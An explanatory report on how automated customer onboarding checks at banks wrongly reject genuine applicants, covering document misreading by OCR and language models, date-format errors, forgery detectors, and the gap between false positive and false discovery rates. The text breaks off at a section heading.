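# Wrongful rejections by AI compliance systems: misread documents and human oversight

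## What does an automated onboarding check do, and what counts as a false positive?

Onboarding is how a bank, a broker or another regulated firm accepts or refuses a new customer. Much of it now happens on a phone. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software then reads the document, compares the two faces, checks the applicant against some lists and returns an answer, sometimes before any employee sees the case. The software sometimes misjudges genuine documents, and the firm may then turn away someone it had no reason to refuse. If the mistake comes from the software itself rather than from one blurred photograph, the next applicant with the same kind of document gets the same answer.

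Firms run these checks because the law requires them to. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that writes rules against money laundering. Its *Recommendation 10*, as published by its Caribbean sister organisation, CFATF, requires financial institutions to identify customers and verify their identity from "reliable, independent source documents, data or information". They must also find out who really owns or controls a corporate customer, understand what the customer wants the account for, and monitor transactions afterwards. Lawyers call these checks on a customer's identity and risk of financial crime "customer due diligence"; the industry calls them KYC, for "know your customer". Firms must refuse some applicants. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, points out that firms must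 screen applicants against blacklists because the rules strictly forbid business with anyone on them.

### One application, from photograph to decision

Suppose someone applies for an account through a bank's app, with nobody from the bank on the line. Most of what should happen next appears, in official language, in the EBA's *Final report and guidelines on the use of remote customer onboarding solutions* (2022). (The EBA is the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator.)

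The first step is capturing the images, which must be readable. The process should stop if the connection drops or another technical fault occurs. Vendors add their own filter at this stage. Sumsub's *Get applicant review status*, technical documentation from a company that sells identity checks, describes a quick pre-check that can reject a poor photograph and stop the remaining checks to save their cost.

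Then software reads the document. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the image into text, and a separate routine reads the machine-readable zone, the block of letters and chevrons along the bottom of a passport's photo page. Later stages mostly use the fields extracted here, so a reading error affects them too. A misread birth date can conflict with the application form or make the applicant appear too young to hold an account.

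The software next checks whether the document is authentic. It compares the document's type, character size and structure with official specimens, such as those in PRADO, the EU's public register of identity documents, and looks for altered data, a swapped portrait or signs that the image is a photo of a screen. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency wrote for government online services, not banks, distinguish three properties that evidence should have: authenticity (it isn't forged or altered), accuracy (its information is correct) and validity (broadly, it hasn't expired). If the software misreads a genuine passport's expiry date as a past date, the passport fails as expired even though it is authentic and accurate.

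The software must also check that the applicant is the person in the document. One algorithm compares a selfie with the document's portrait. A liveness test, which may ask the applicant to blink or move, guards against someone holding up a picture. If the evidence is too poor to decide, the EBA says the firm should restart the process or send the applicant to a face-to-face check. That route, if the firm offers it, keeps a technical failure from becoming a refusal.

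The bank then searches for the applicant's name in sanctions lists, watchlists and often news archives. The applicant may share a name with someone in those records, and even a perfectly read passport may not be enough to tell the two apart. The results are combined into a risk score, and a decision follows. Sumsub's system returns GREEN (approved) or RED (declined), although a case with incorrect data or an unusual type of document can go "on hold" for a compliance expert. In the company's sample response for developers, the whole review takes 19 seconds.

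### Where rules, classifiers and agents do the work

A fixed rule is logic that a person wrote, such as rejecting any document whose expiry date has passed. A trained classifier learns from examples instead. A face matcher or forgery detector typically returns a confidence score, which is the system's numerical estimate of how likely its reading or decision is to be right, and someone has to choose the threshold for passing. The newest layer is the language-model agent, a large language model that receives a task and some tools and works through several steps by itself.

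*How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises banks on such projects, assigns the simple steps to rules, and name screening and customer risk rating to "analytical AI" (mostly classifiers and scoring models). Generative AI extracts data from documents and summarises news coverage, while agents run the onboarding from end to end and people handle the exceptions. In an opinion piece, *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, Patil, Bid and Basu (2026), who all work for IBM, likewise expect agents to replace a sequence of separate checks. The research paper *Agentic AI Microservice Framework for Deepfake and Document Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes agents that coordinate the liveness test, deepfake check, OCR and identity linking, and reroute a case when an input looks uncertain.

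*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a narrower design, in which the agent's judgement consists of confidence scores with written justifications. For each news article, the agent retrieves the most relevant passages and prompts a language model to rate its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the text describes a person with the applicant's name. The program then averages the scores over all the articles. CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese summary of an October 2026 McKinsey report, lists deciding whether bad news concerns the right person among the judgement tasks on which AI does worse than on tasks that data can settle.

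It is difficult to tell how far banks have adopted agents, because most of the evidence consists of announcements. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs teams up with Anthropic to automate banking tasks* (2026) reported in February that the bank had spent six months building agents for work including client due diligence and onboarding. Its technology chief described the effort as "in the early stages", according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic’s AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*. By November, Pincovski's *Northern Trust deploys AI onboarding agent* (2026) had reported a deployment at another American bank.

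The Swiss Incore Bank, with the technology firms Kyndryl and Google Cloud, completed a proof of concept in which AI agents extracted and validated customer data, scored the risk and recorded the decision. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports the companies' own figure of "up to 99% accuracy" in extracting data from onboarding documents, with no stated unit, such as fields or documents. If it means that 99% of fields are correct, and errors are independent, about one in ten documents with ten fields each would contain at least one error.

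### Three outcomes under one name

People in the industry use "false positive" for at least three different events, and figures for one are regularly cited in arguments about another.

"False positive" most often means an alert that an analyst later clears. An alert is a flag that a screening or monitoring system raises for someone to examine, not yet a decision against the customer. FinTech Global's *Why agentic AI is KYC’s last best hope* gives "false positive rates" of 80 to 90% for rules-based monitoring, but no method for the figure. It almost certainly means that analysts clear 80 to 90% of alerts, not that banks flag 80 to 90% of their honest customers. Clearing these alerts takes analysts' time, and the customers may never know about them.

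A request for more documents is different from a final rejection. In its documentation, Sumsub calls such a request RETRY and reserves it for minor problems, such as a mismatch in a name or address. The applicant sees a message, uploads a new photograph and may then pass the check.

The serious outcome is a rejection that Sumsub marks FINAL, for fraud, a sanctions hit or similar findings, after which the applicant cannot submit anything further. A *wrongful rejection* occurs when a firm refuses a legitimate applicant, or blocks them without a way forward, because a check failed that should have passed. Sumsub's *Get started with API* puts final rejections at "only 1-2%" of cases and advises client firms to block these applicants and let them resolve the issue through support. Sumsub again gives no method for its figure, which covers all final rejections and doesn't show how many were mistaken.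 Its *Delegate rejected applicants for manual review* suggests that client firms look again at people rejected on a watchlist match, "to make sure that the refusal is fair".

A request to retry can lead to a rejection. Sumsub limits the number of uploads and automatically rejects, for spam, any applicant who exceeds the limit. Someone whose genuine document the software cannot read can therefore be rejected after photographing it repeatedly, without anyone having found anything wrong. The applicant may also learn little about the reason. In the sample response in Sumsub's documentation, the comment to the firm about a declined applicant reads "Suspected fraudulent account," while the comment to the applicant begins "We could not verify your profile."

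### Two rates, one example

Even for rejections alone, the question of how often the system is wrong has two quite different answers. In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 10,000 applications in a month, 100 of them fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraudulent applications but also rejects 3% of the legitimate ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
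| Legitimate | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate applicants whom the system flags or rejects, which here is 297 out of 9,900, or 3%. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged or rejected applicants who are legitimate, which here is 297 out of 387, or about 77%. Both rates describe the same month at the same bank, so a vendor and a consumer group could both truthfully report its results, the vendor saying that the system lets 97% of legitimate applicants through and the group that about three in four of the people it flags or rejects are legitimate.

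The gap arises because honest applicants vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, so a small share of them is still a lot of people. In general, if *p* is the share of applicants who are fraudulent, *t* the share of those that the system catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *t p*].

If the fraudulent share rises from 1% to 5% and the system stays the same, the false discovery rate falls to about 39% (285 wrongful rejections and 450 correct ones). A false discovery rate from one bank is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another bank with a different mix of applicants, and neither rate can be substituted for the other.

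A system can have a false positive rate of 3% even if none of its components is badly built. If an applicant has to pass three independent checks, and each wrongly fails 1% of legitimate people, together they wrongly fail 2.97%. NIST's limit on how often a face-matching algorithm may fail to recognise the right person is also 1%.

### Random and systematic error

The example leaves open who the 297 people are, and a great deal depends on it.

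If the errors are random, caused by glare on one photograph or a shaky hand on another, retries would fix most of them. If all 297 tried again with the same 3% chance of failing, about nine would fail twice.

Now suppose that 300 of the month's legitimate applicants carry a document with a date format that the software misreads, and that 297 of them fail. The overall false positive rate is still 3%, but it is 99% for holders of that document and zero for everyone else. This is *systematic error*, an error that recurs for every case sharing some feature. The software will misread a new photograph of the same document in the same way. If the bank's monthly dashboard shows only the total, it looks the same in both situations.

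Language models add some random error of their own. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, a news-agency account of McKinsey's October report, describes a bank that ran ten evaluations across its onboarding process and set minimums of 80% for accuracy and 70% for consistency between repeated runs. In published evaluations, consistency ranged from 72% to 100%, and in the weakest, about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. Repeated runs expose this defect but not systematic errors, because software that misreads a date format the same way every time would score 100% on consistency.

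NIST's guidelines limit one kind of systematic error. A face-matching system may perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole, and it must meet that limit using one fixed threshold for everyone. If the system fails to recognise 0.6% of all rightful applicants, its failure rate for any one group may be at most 0.75%. The characteristics a provider must consider include sex, age and skin tone, where these affect performance, but not document type.

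### What a firm loses by each kind of mistake

A firm that admits a criminal can be publicly fined. Thomson Reuters' *Customer onboarding*, a vendor's guide, reports that the investment firm SoFi had to pay $1.1 million in fines in May 2024, after investigators found that it had been lax in verifying identities and that fraudsters had used hundreds of fictitious or stolen ones to take $2.5 million. Penalties in the big money-laundering cases are far higher. Refusing good customers also loses a firm money, and the same guide warns that applicants who find the checks too slow will go to a competitor. But that loss is spread over many people, each worth a modest amount to the firm, and no regulator fines the firm for it.

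NIST's standards allow at most one false match in 10,000 (the wrong person passes) but up to one false non-match in 100 (the right person fails). A decent argument for allowing more false non-matches is that the right person can usually try again, while an impostor who gets in may do damage at once. That argument is weaker when trying again does not help, as with a systematic error.

Under the EBA's guidelines, a firm that discovers errors in its onboarding system should at least review all the business relationships they affected and consider whether to apply further checks, limit transactions, end the relationship, report it to the authorities or change the customer's risk category. These steps are a minimum, but they all concern customers the firm accepted, and none addresses applicants whom the same errors kept out. The firm must also carry out a special review of the system when it perceives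 an increase in fraud attempts, but a jump in refusals would trigger one only if somebody first recognised it as a malfunction.

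## How does a genuine document come to be misread?

Software that checks an electricity bill copies the characters from the image, converts them into a standard form and then draws a conclusion, for instance that the bill is less than three months old. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues that a system should store the results of these steps separately, so that anyone investigating an error can tell which step caused it. For example, software could copy the amount "1.250,00 EUR" exactly but convert it to one and a quarter euros, when in much of Europe it means one thousand two hundred and fifty.

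Errors can occur at each step. They can also occur earlier, when the applicant photographs the document, and later, when the software compares the document with others or decides whether it is forged.

### From the photograph to the characters

An applicant photographs a creased payslip at an angle under a kitchen lamp, and the phone compresses the file before sending it. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, lists distorted perspective, uneven lighting, motion blur and compression among the limits of phone cameras.

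*A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, measures how much poor images reduce the accuracy of extraction software. The test used 120 real documents from the bank's KYC work. These were company financial statements and payslips, about 3,000 scanned pages in English, Chinese and Indonesian, and the software had to find 12 kinds of value, such as revenue, net profit and net pay. The best version cropped, straightened and cleaned each page, ran OCR, picked out the relevant pages and passed those to a small vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). It got 87.27% of the values right. Without the cleaning step, accuracy fell to 71%. Nearly all of that loss came from the financial statements, while accuracy on payslips, which are mostly a page or two long, fell by only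 two points. In the bank's process, analysts confirm or correct every value before anyone uses it, so these errors need not reach a customer.

Poor images are mostly due to chance, and taking a second photograph helps, but sometimes the problem is in the document itself. In *CC-OCR v2*, a benchmark of 7,093 document-reading tasks, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did markedly worse on smeared text and on text under a stamp, and that it handled dot-matrix print less well than the leading models. If a water company still prints its bills on a dot-matrix printer, all its customers face the same disadvantage, however carefully they photograph the bill.

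Before extracting anything, the software usually has to identify the type of document, because the type determines which fields to look for and which rules to apply. If it mistakes a residence permit for a national identity card, it may read the permit's category code as the card number and report that the number is invalid. Or it may read the permit's date of issue as an expiry date and conclude that the document expired years ago. In both cases, every step after the initial mistake works as designed. OCBC's figures don't cover this kind of error, because Han and colleagues defined the fields for each document type in advance and the pipeline they describe has no sorting step.

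Software can also misread single characters, such as a 7 as a 1. One wrong character makes the whole field wrong, so even a low error rate matters. SprintHive, a South African company that sells document-reading software, claims in its white paper *Can You Teach AI to Understand Bank Statements?* (2026) that a 2% character error rate can make 15 to 20% of the data wrong. The arithmetic is about right if errors are independent, because a 2% rate then leaves at least one wrong digit in 15% of eight-digit dates and 18% of ten-digit document numbers.

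Passports have some protection against misreading. Their machine-readable zone includes check digits, which the issuing authority calculates from the document number, the birth date and the expiry date. If the software misreads one of those digits, the check usually fails and the software can ask for another photograph. The name has no check digit, and a utility bill typically has nothing similar for its date or address. Lonkar objects that the usual character error rate gives a wrong letter in the small print the same weight as a change from 1,250.00 to 12,500.00.

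### Right characters, wrong meaning

For the larger models, copying a document's characters is now easier than extraction, which means putting values into the right named fields. Peng and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on both tasks, with 94 out of 100 for transcribing text and 69 for extraction. The tasks use different samples and scoring rules, so the gap between the scores is not an exact measure, but all 13 models that run on servers scored lower on extraction than on transcription.

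The benchmark's designers deleted samples that even small models could solve and added failures collected from working systems, so these aren't error rates for ordinary paperwork. Many of the designers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models came first overall, although Google's model did best on these two tasks.

A model can read a value correctly but put it in the wrong field. This happens easily with names. A Hungarian identity card gives the family name first, as in Nagy Anna. Software that expects the given name first records Anna as the surname, and the record then doesn't match the application form, where she typed each name into a labelled box.

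A word's position on an identity card is often the only sign of whether it is a surname, a birthplace or an issuing office. *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task* (2025) describes a test on 400 synthetic Chinese identity documents, scored by whether the software returned each name with the right identity number. Results on scanned cards varied considerably with the OCR engine. The researchers blame the weak results of one engine, EasyOCR, on its failure to preserve the layout. The later stages received the right words, but without the layout there was no reliable way to identify which field each word belonged to.

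Transliteration causes a different problem, because a name may have more than one correct spelling. The Russian name Юлия becomes Iuliia under the international rules for passports, while the same woman's British bank probably spells it Yulia. Both documents are genuine, but the names differ even if the software reads both perfectly.

Addresses are hard to extract because the software has to pick the right one from several that may appear on an electricity bill: the supplier's address, the customer's postal address and the address where the electricity is supplied. SprintHive reports that the name and address fields were the least reliable in all the models it tried, including one it trained on South African bank statements. The company doesn't give error rates or the number of documents tested, so its report only suggests where errors may be more common.

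Software can misread amounts of money, as it can dates and names. In OCBC's test, it sometimes got the scale wrong in Indonesian accounts, which stated figures in thousands or millions and marked this with a heading such as "IDR'000" or the words *ribuan* (thousands) or *juta* (millions). A company's revenue can then appear to be a thousandth of its true size, which would look suspicious beside the size of its transfers. Han and colleagues also found errors when companies used different words for revenue, such as "income" or "sales".

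### A date-format error, worked through

Suppose a bank accepts a utility bill as proof of address if the bill is no more than three months old, and its checker reads dates month-first, as Americans write them. On 4 December 2026, the bank receives bills from a supplier that writes the day first.

| Printed on the bill | True date | Date the checker records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03/11/2026 | 3 November | 11 March | Rejected as almost nine months old |
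| 12/10/2026 | 12 October | 10 December | Rejected as a possible forgery, dated six days in the future |
| 20/11/2026 | 20 November | 20 November | Accepted |
| 10/11/2026 | 10 November | 11 October | Accepted, with the wrong date |

The checker gets the date on the 20 November bill right only because 20 can't be a month, so the program falls back on the other order. It read every character on all four bills correctly, so a confidence score based on how clearly the software could make out the characters will be high for all of them. A bank that sends only low-confidence cases to its staff will therefore not send them any of these bills.

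Ninety-two dates, from 4 September to 4 December, satisfy the bank's rule. The checker reads 55 of them correctly because the day is greater than 12. On three more (9 September, 10 October and 11 November), the day and the month are the same number, so their order makes no difference. Bills with another six dates pass because the swapped date also falls within the three months. Bills with the other 28 dates fail, 25 as too old and three as dated in the future. If the supplier sends out its bills evenly over the calendar, the bank turns away 30% of the supplier's customers who apply on 4 December.

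But suppliers often bill a household on the same day every month. A household billed on the 3rd will fail with any bill it could send, because 3 October, 3 November and 3 December all turn into dates in March. Asking for a more recent bill doesn't help. Neighbours billed on the 20th never have this problem. So even among people who receive day-first bills, the error repeatedly affects the same households.

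If the applicant uploads the same photograph of the 12 October bill again on 10 December, the bill passes because the date the checker records is no longer in the future. An engineer who investigates the complaint a week after the rejection may therefore run the document through the system and find nothing wrong with it.

The error also lets in documents that should fail. The checker records a bill dated 11/03/2026, meaning 11 March, as 3 November, making the bill look newer than it is.

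None of this is hard to fix once somebody knows about it. The bill often shows which date format it uses, for example through a billing period that ends on 19/11/2026 or through the supplier's country. Where nothing shows the format, Lonkar would mark the record as ambiguous rather than let the software pick a date.

### What tests show about dates

Language models use more context than a fixed rule does to interpret a date, but they don't remove the ambiguity. *Kanana* (2025), a technical report on a bilingual Korean and English model, includes a sample answer in which the model converts four dates to a single format. It reads 01/02/2022 month-first and 02-01-22 day-first, so both become 2 January. The model may have inferred the order for slashes and the order for hyphens from the other two dates, 12/31/2021 and 31-12-21, each of which allows only one order. A lone date on a bill provides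 less evidence of the intended order. This is also only one sample answer, so it doesn't show how often models guess right.

Date format affected older models' accuracy. *DateLogicQA* (2024) tested 12 language models on questions involving dates. They answered 57% correctly when the month appeared as a word after the year, and 31% when the date was written as a year and the number of the day within that year. Those models are at least two years old and were given typed text, not photographs.

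*Date Fragments* (2025) examines tokenisation as a possible cause. This step cuts text into pieces before a language model processes it, and may cut a date in odd places. The paper's benchmark presents the same dates in many formats and asks, for example, whether 20251403 and 14 March 2025 are the same day. A high score on this benchmark would not reassure a bank. The grading instructions in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accept any valid interpretation of an ambiguous date. That is fair in a test of reasoning, but a model could earn full marks for reading 03/11/2026 as 11 March, the answer that gets the customer rejected.

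The study closest to the onboarding problem used cheques. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues at the insurer John Hancock generated 750 synthetic cheques and had 11 systems extract the payee, amount, date and bank. The date was the hardest field for four of the five commercial systems, mainly because they returned every string on the cheque that resembled a date. About a third of the dates GPT-4.1 returned were wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 686 wrong dates and 304 right ones. (Both models are older than the ones Peng and colleagues tested.) The researchers tried five changes to GPT-4.1's instructions, including a stated date format and worked examples, and its accuracy on dates went from about 79% to about 81%.

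A utility bill has several dates on it: the date of issue, the payment deadline, and the start and end of the billing period. If a system extracts all of them, a later rule has to select one, and a rule that selects the earliest will make a recent bill look old.

### Genuine documents that disagree

A firm usually compares the passport with the application form, the bill and perhaps a bank statement, and treats a conflict between them as a warning sign.

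Suppose an applicant was born on 4 November 1990. The machine-readable zone of her passport stores this as 901104, always in the order year, month, day. Her driving licence gives it as 04.11.1990, which software that expects the month first records as 11 April. Each document passes when checked alone, but together they appear to show different dates of birth, which could suggest that one is stolen or altered. An applicant whose name is spelled Iuliia in her passport and Yulia in her bank records can also fail the comparison, even if the software reads both spellings correctly.

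Some false conflicts come from comparing the wrong quantities. Lonkar's invented documents include an invoice and the notice of its payment. Lonkar points out that the invoice total should match the gross payment, before deductions, not the net amount received. Payslips raise the same issue at onboarding. If a payslip shows gross pay of 3,000 and the bank statement shows a deposit of 2,300, a naive comparison treats the 700 withheld for income tax as a discrepancy.

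Asking for more documents makes spurious conflicts more likely. Two documents allow one comparison and four allow six, and each comparison can produce a false mismatch. A bank that responds to an apparent mismatch by requesting another document may therefore find another mismatch.

### Unfamiliar layouts that look like forgeries

Detecting a forgery is harder than reading a document, because it requires judging whether the document looks as it should. According to Das and colleagues, early detectors checked watermarks, fonts and layout against fixed rules. From about 2015, researchers trained neural networks on examples. The networks did well in controlled tests but poorly on other collections of documents and other kinds of attack.

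That weakness can harm honest applicants. A detector trained on a few thousand examples of driving licences has no other information about what the issuing office prints. A genuine licence that has a new design, is a regional variant or is badly worn may differ from those examples as much as a forgery does.

In a white paper on its product, SprintHive describes a check that learns the structure of particular documents and looks for variations from the norm. The company also warns that models that read documents make mistakes when banks change the layout of their statements. A new layout could lead the check to flag genuine statements, because every one would differ from the structure it had learned. SprintHive doesn't report that this has happened.

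The best-known figure in the survey by Das and colleagues measures missed fakes rather than rejected genuine documents. They tested publicly available models on synthetic identity cards of kinds the models had not seen before, and under strict security settings even the strongest missed more than 25% of the attacks. The two error rates are connected because both depend on the threshold for flagging a document as suspicious. A firm worried about missed fakes can lower that threshold, which catches more of them but also rejects more genuine documents, likely starting with unfamiliar ones.

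### When a language model fills a gap

When an older OCR program can't read a word, it tends to return nonsense, which is easy to spot. A language model generates probable text, so when the image is hard to read, it may return plausible text that isn't on the page. Peng and colleagues found that models made up plausible wording for official seals they couldn't read. Some models switched to English when reading text in less common languages.

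Patel and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 2,998 synthetic cheques. The model then read similar cheques almost perfectly, but when they gave it 400 Indian-style cheques, with the day first in the date, it returned 06/05/2024 for every one. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which every cheque was from 2024. A model with this defect could reject all of a country's cheques for the same reason.

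*Beyond Visual Evidence* (2026) tests whether a model fills in someone's details with those of another person in its training data. The researchers use about 15,750 samples of identity cards, passports and driving licences from public datasets, and add noise to a small number of the licences so that the images no longer contain enough information. They then check whether the model's answers match an identity it saw in training on two of three fields: family name, given name and document number. An onboarding system with this fault could put a stranger's name on an applicant's file, which would then not match her own documents.

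Inference is sometimes useful. SprintHive describes a row on a bank statement that listed a withdrawal of 200 rand and, in a separate column, a fee of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded 200. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out from the running balance that 210 had left the account, and recorded that. SprintHive counts 210 as correct, which it is for someone reconciling balances but not for someone who wants to know what the withdrawal column contains. Because the same ability can lead to a correct reading of one document and an incorrect reading of another, there is good reason to keep what the page contains separate from what the model concluded.

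Instructions can discourage a model from guessing. In their prompt for dividends, Han and colleagues ask the model to leave the field blank if it is unsure and to give a reason. A blank is safer than a made-up value as long as a person sees it, but the applicant is no better off if the next step is a rule that rejects incomplete files.

### How the published figures compare

The main results come from very different materials, which include only one set of real documents with both a stated size and a score.

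| Source | Documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 120 real KYC documents at OCBC | 87% of values right; 97% on payslips, 84% on financial statements |
| Peng and colleagues | Deliberately difficult samples of many types | Best extraction score 69 out of 100 |
| Patel and colleagues | 750 synthetic cheques | All four fields right on 45% of cheques for the best commercial system, and on 89% for the best specially trained model |
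| SprintHive (company claim) | South African bank statements, number not stated | No overall accuracy for the newest models it tried |
| Kyndryl (2026) (company claim) | Onboarding documents at Incore Bank, number not stated | "Up to 99%" accuracy in extraction |

Kyndryl's announcement of 31 August is the original source of the figure for Incore Bank. The figure covers data extraction, not the risk scores or decisions based on that data. Incore serves businesses and other financial institutions, so its files are probably more like OCBC's company accounts than like a passport and a gas bill.

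The words "up to" matter here because accuracy can vary widely between types of document. OCBC's pipeline got 96.92% of the values on payslips right, but only 83.95% of those on financial statements. Its developers could truthfully have advertised accuracy of "up to 97%", yet for a bank that bought the system to read company accounts, it would have got about one value in six wrong. Kyndryl's system may well be better, but nobody can tell from the announcement.

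SprintHive's white paper tests better models and draws harsher conclusions. The company tried Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro on genuine statements from its own operations. The paper puts the accuracy of vision-language models at 73 to 85% in live use, against about 98% in benchmarks, but its results table attributes those figures to GPT-4o, which is much older than the four models tested. For the newer models, it reports mainly cost and delay, which averaged eight and a half minutes per statement. SprintHive sells a rival system that combines 67 detectors, so it has an interest in the conclusion that no single model is good enough.

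SprintHive tried four leading models from three companies, and all of them put the same wrong label on a payment to a mobile phone company, apparently because the description included the words "prepaid purchase". Firms sometimes run two models on a document and accept the result if they agree. That works only when the models make different mistakes, so checking any two of these models against each other would have missed this error.

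A model that reads the text on a form well can still misread its tick-boxes. Patel and colleagues also tested insurance application forms with 36 fields. On the 22 ordinary text fields, GPT-4.1 and a small model trained for the task were both right about 93% of the time. On nine tick-boxes and similar flags, the small model scored 99% and GPT-4.1 scored 48%. Bank account applications also have tick-boxes, for instance for applicants to declare that they are US taxpayers or hold senior public office. If a model reads an empty box as ticked, it can place an ordinary applicant in a high-risk category because of a declaration she never made.

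### From wrong fields to rejected groups

Even when a system reads each field with high accuracy, many files will contain an error. If it reads each field correctly with probability *q*, and errors are independent, it reads all *n* fields in a file correctly with probability *q*ⁿ. For files with 12 fields, 99% accuracy per field leaves about 11% of files with at least one error (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114), and 95% accuracy leaves about 46%.

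The cheque test shows that a good average can be misleading. The five commercial systems had F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.93 over all fields. F1 combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values that the system finds. Yet the best system got all four fields right on fewer than half the cheques. Part of the reason is that F1 can be fairly high even when many returned values are wrong. GPT-4.1 scored 0.79 on dates, although about a third of the dates it returned were wrong.

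Independence is also a poor assumption, and it fails in two ways.

Errors within a file tend to occur together. A shadow across a page spoils several fields at once, and a mistake about the document type spoils nearly all of them. The same number of errors then affects fewer files. OCBC's accuracy figures correspond to 97 wrong values out of 762, with 91 in 81 financial statements and six in 39 payslips. Depending on how closely they cluster, these errors could affect as few as 15 of the 120 documents or as many as 87, with the same per-field accuracy of 87.27%.

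Errors recur across documents that share a feature, such as a supplier, an issuing country, a script or a print format. A good average accuracy can hide these systematic errors.

In the date example, the checker misreads 34 of the 92 possible dates, counting the six that pass anyway. Suppose 2.7% of the bills the bank receives put the day first, and the checker reads every other date correctly. Its accuracy on dates is then 99%. The bank rejects fewer than 1% of the applicants who send it a bill, but 30% of those with a day-first bill, including everyone in that group whose supplier bills on the 3rd.

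The choice of model partly determines whose documents are misread. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 lost more accuracy than its rivals on several non-Latin scripts and Claude Opus 4.8 was weaker on East Asian text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did particularly well on Arabic script. A bank that switches models may improve its average accuracy but start rejecting people it would previously have accepted.

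Banks can test each group separately, but small groups are hard to test. If a bank tries its system on 30 bills from one supplier and finds no errors, the true error rate for that supplier could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Lonkar adds that documents from a single source are not independent observations, so 30 bills printed from one template may provide much less evidence than 30 different ones. Comparing two groups' average scores can also mislead if one group contains more easy documents. OCBC's best pipeline scored 92.81% on documents in languages other than English, compared with 87.27% overall. This doesn't show that foreign-language customers are safe from errors, because more than half of those documents were payslips, which are easier to process, compared with about one in seven of the English ones.

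## How many legitimate customers are rejected, and why is the number so poorly known?

No reliable public figure exists for the share of legitimate applicants that banks reject by mistake. Most of the percentages in circulation measure something else, such as the share of alerts that analysts later clear or the share of companies unhappy with their software. The best evidence comes from US government tests in which people known to be genuine tried to prove their identity. The most accurate complete product rejected about one in ten of them, and the least accurate rejected more than half. A bank can't easily measure this rate among its own applicants because it rarely learns whether the people it rejected were legitimate.

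### Percentages of alerts and percentages of firms

The highest figures, from 90% to over 98%, concern alerts. FinTech Global's *AI cuts KYC drudgery, but who keeps the final call?* (2026) repeats a claim by Duna, a vendor, that 90 to 95% of alerts in screening and transaction monitoring are false. Duna credits the claim to McKinsey. The article adds that analysts therefore review at least nineteen clean cases for every genuine one, which is true at 95%, but at 90% the number is nine. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, a research review by Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), states that over 98% of money-laundering alarms can be false positives.

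These are false discovery rates, and the alarms that Jensen and Iosifidis discuss concern existing customers. Suppose a bank with 100,000 customers gets alarms about 500 of them in a month and its officers dismiss 490. Then 98% of the alarms were false, but the false alarms concerned less than half a percent of the customers, and those customers may have lost nothing.

Other figures count firms rather than rejected customers. According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When the Customer You Rejected Was Real* (2026), 43% of firms that run their identity checks entirely in-house report excessive false positives. PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, produced the underlying report with Trulioo, which sells identity checks and so benefits if in-house checking looks bad. The survey counts a firm that wrongly refuses one applicant in 200 the same as a firm that wrongly refuses one in five, if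 both consider their rate excessive.

An earlier survey by the same partners, PYMNTS Intelligence's *When 'Good Enough' Isn't Enough* (2026), covered 350 firms in August and September 2025. Among the financial firms, 29.6% said false positives were too high, and 41% said in answer to a separate question that they had lost business because of false positives. The same share, 29.6%, gave a low rate of false positives or drop-outs as a reason for trusting their systems. The published percentages all fit a group of 71 financial firms, so 29.6% would be 21 of them. Even if those 71 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 41%. Firms can also report only the false positives they know about.

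Some vendors claim that firms wrongly reject 30% of applications, but they don't say what sample or period the figure covers, or how anyone determined that the rejections were wrong.

For *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked 34 firms how many accounts they had declined, why, and how many complaints they had received. The data on access to accounts was "limited or unclear", according to JD Supra's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures*. In a 2024 update, the FCA repeated that dormant accounts and concerns about financial crime were by far the most common reasons firms gave for declining, suspending or closing accounts. The regulator also found that rejection rates for basic bank accounts, which are meant for people who struggle to get an ordinary one, varied widely between firms. *Firms told to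 make it easier for people to apply* reported the FCA's concern that some firms were rejecting too many applicants.

The reason a firm records for refusing a customer doesn't show whether the refusal was correct. If software misreads the date on a genuine bill and flags the bill as forged, the firm will file the refusal under financial crime, along with the real forgeries.

### A test on 3,991 genuine people

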